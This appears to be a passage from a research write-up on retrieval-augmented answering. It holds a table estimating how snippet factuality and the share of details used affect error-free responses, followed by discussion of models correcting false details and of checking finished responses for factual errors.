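| Share of errors in details that the response uses | 65% factual | 83% factual | 98% factual |
|---|---|---|---|
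| 100% | 12% | 39% | 90% |
| 50% | 38% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 70% | 84% | 98% |

The three columns correspond to Majumder and colleagues' generated snippets before selection, generated snippets after selection, and retrieved snippets after selection.

Short answers use few details, so they belong near the bottom of the table. This may partly explain the weak correlations that Chen and colleagues found between factuality and validity. A reply to a visitor who asks for help planning a day at the Ellery Ferry Museum may mention the price, opening hours, café, exhibits and ferry, so nearly every error matters.

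The calculation assumes that the reader repeats every false detail it uses. After giving their own answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not follow a false sentence about 15% of the time. If the reader corrected 15% of the false details, the figure in the first row for the 83% pool would rise from 39% to 46%.

Since only the details in the response matter, a system can save work by checking the finished response instead of every claim in every snippet. That check would also catch errors that the answering model adds, which may include some of the ungrounded claims that Amani and colleagues found in chatbot responses. But if a claim on which the rest depends turns out to be false, the system has to rewrite the response or retrieve new material.
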